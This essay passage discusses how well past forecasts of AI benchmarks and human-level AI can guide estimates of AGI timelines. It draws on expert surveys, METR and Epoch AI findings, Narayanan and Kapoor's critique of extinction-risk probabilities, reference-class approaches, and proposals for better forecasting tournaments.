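LEAP's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and, if AGI arrives this century, expected it by about 2050. Counting from 2026, that is four years until AI completes the tasks and another 20 until AGI. If AI completes the tasks in 2027 instead, the experts will have made a large error about the test, but the total wait for AGI will fall only from 24 years to 21 unless the 20-year gap also shrinks.

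Whether panelists should also shorten the remaining part of their forecasts depends on their reasons for it. Someone who expects twenty more years because AI still has many similar tests to master should shorten that estimate, because AI has mastered tests faster than expected. That progress is much less informative for someone whose twenty years rest on the things in real jobs that no test measures. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench. Its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research in a company with millions of lines of code, so a high score does not show that AI could take over that research.

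Two of the records let us compare people's accuracy about the near future with their views of the distant future, but so far this has not shown whose dates for human-level AI are better. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate about the near future than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance. The persuasion tournament found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk, though it did not compare accuracy with dates for AGI.

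The speedup that surprised the AI Futures Project is more directly relevant to human-level AI than a test score, because faster research would bring every later milestone closer. If METR's estimate is right, forecasters who expected no such effect for years should shorten their estimates of both parts of the wait. But the estimate is rough and covers only one company, so it is weaker evidence than the Navier–Stokes proof, even though the speedup matters more.

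### Is there any past record to learn from?

All of these comparisons assume that past forecasts can tell us something about those not yet resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, dispute this for forecasts of human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class, but extinction caused by AI has no reference class because nothing like it has happened before. There is also no reliable theory to take the place of past cases, as physics partly does for asteroid impacts. They argue that the forecasts are therefore guesses expressed as numbers, and that combining many people's guesses doesn't help if most of them share the same biases.

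A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem either, because skill at forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. Superforecasters who now give dates for AGI earned their reputation on geopolitics, and their poor forecasts of AI benchmark results are a reason to doubt that their skill extends to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply only part of the objection to AI milestones. They think that benchmark scores and economic effects can be forecast, and that someone who has predicted several milestones well will probably predict others well. But they object that the outcomes are either vague or trivial. They cite a Metaculus question on which users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. They agree with that figure, but only because the question defines parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they consider weak evidence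 of whether AI can replace workers.

Human-level AI falls between their two cases. It would happen once and has no close precedent, like extinction, but it lies at the end of trends that people can measure on the way, like a milestone. One of their arguments against extinction forecasts is also much weaker here. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to expose someone who never gives a probability below 1%, because such a person goes wrong only on very rare events. Forecasters give human-level AI much larger probabilities, which can be tested over time, though slowly. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that the median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022. It didn't arrive, but someone who had given it no chance would have scored only slightly better, since the median respondent had put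 90% on the same result.

One reply to the objection is that no event is wholly unique. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, has argued that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also be classed as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies this approach to AI and finds that reasonable choices of past cases put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. AI does therefore have reference classes, but the highest estimate they give is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which supports most of the objection.

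Others reply that the uncertainty remains even if we don't use probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk. This is a fair point against their policy conclusion, but it doesn't answer their criticism of the numbers. Distrusting a forecast of 2050 also doesn't give us a reason to believe 2030 or 2100 instead.

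Two sets of past forecasts suggest opposite corrections to predicted dates for human-level AI. A date of 2050 is probably too late if it errs like the benchmark forecasts made since 2021, and probably too early if it errs like the predictions of human-level AI made since the 1960s. The benchmark forecasts are relevant because they concern current systems, and the older predictions because they concern human-level AI itself. A forecaster who expects AI to advance mainly by mastering more tests should give more weight to the benchmark forecasts, while one who thinks the hard part is something the tests don't measure should give more weight to the older predictions.

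Better-chosen questions could bring the two records closer together. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate scores for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer forecasts of changes in the labour market, or measurements of how people's work changes when they use AI, although these are harder to define. A forecaster who kept getting such questions right would have a record of predicting the kind of change that human-level AI would bring, which few people have today.
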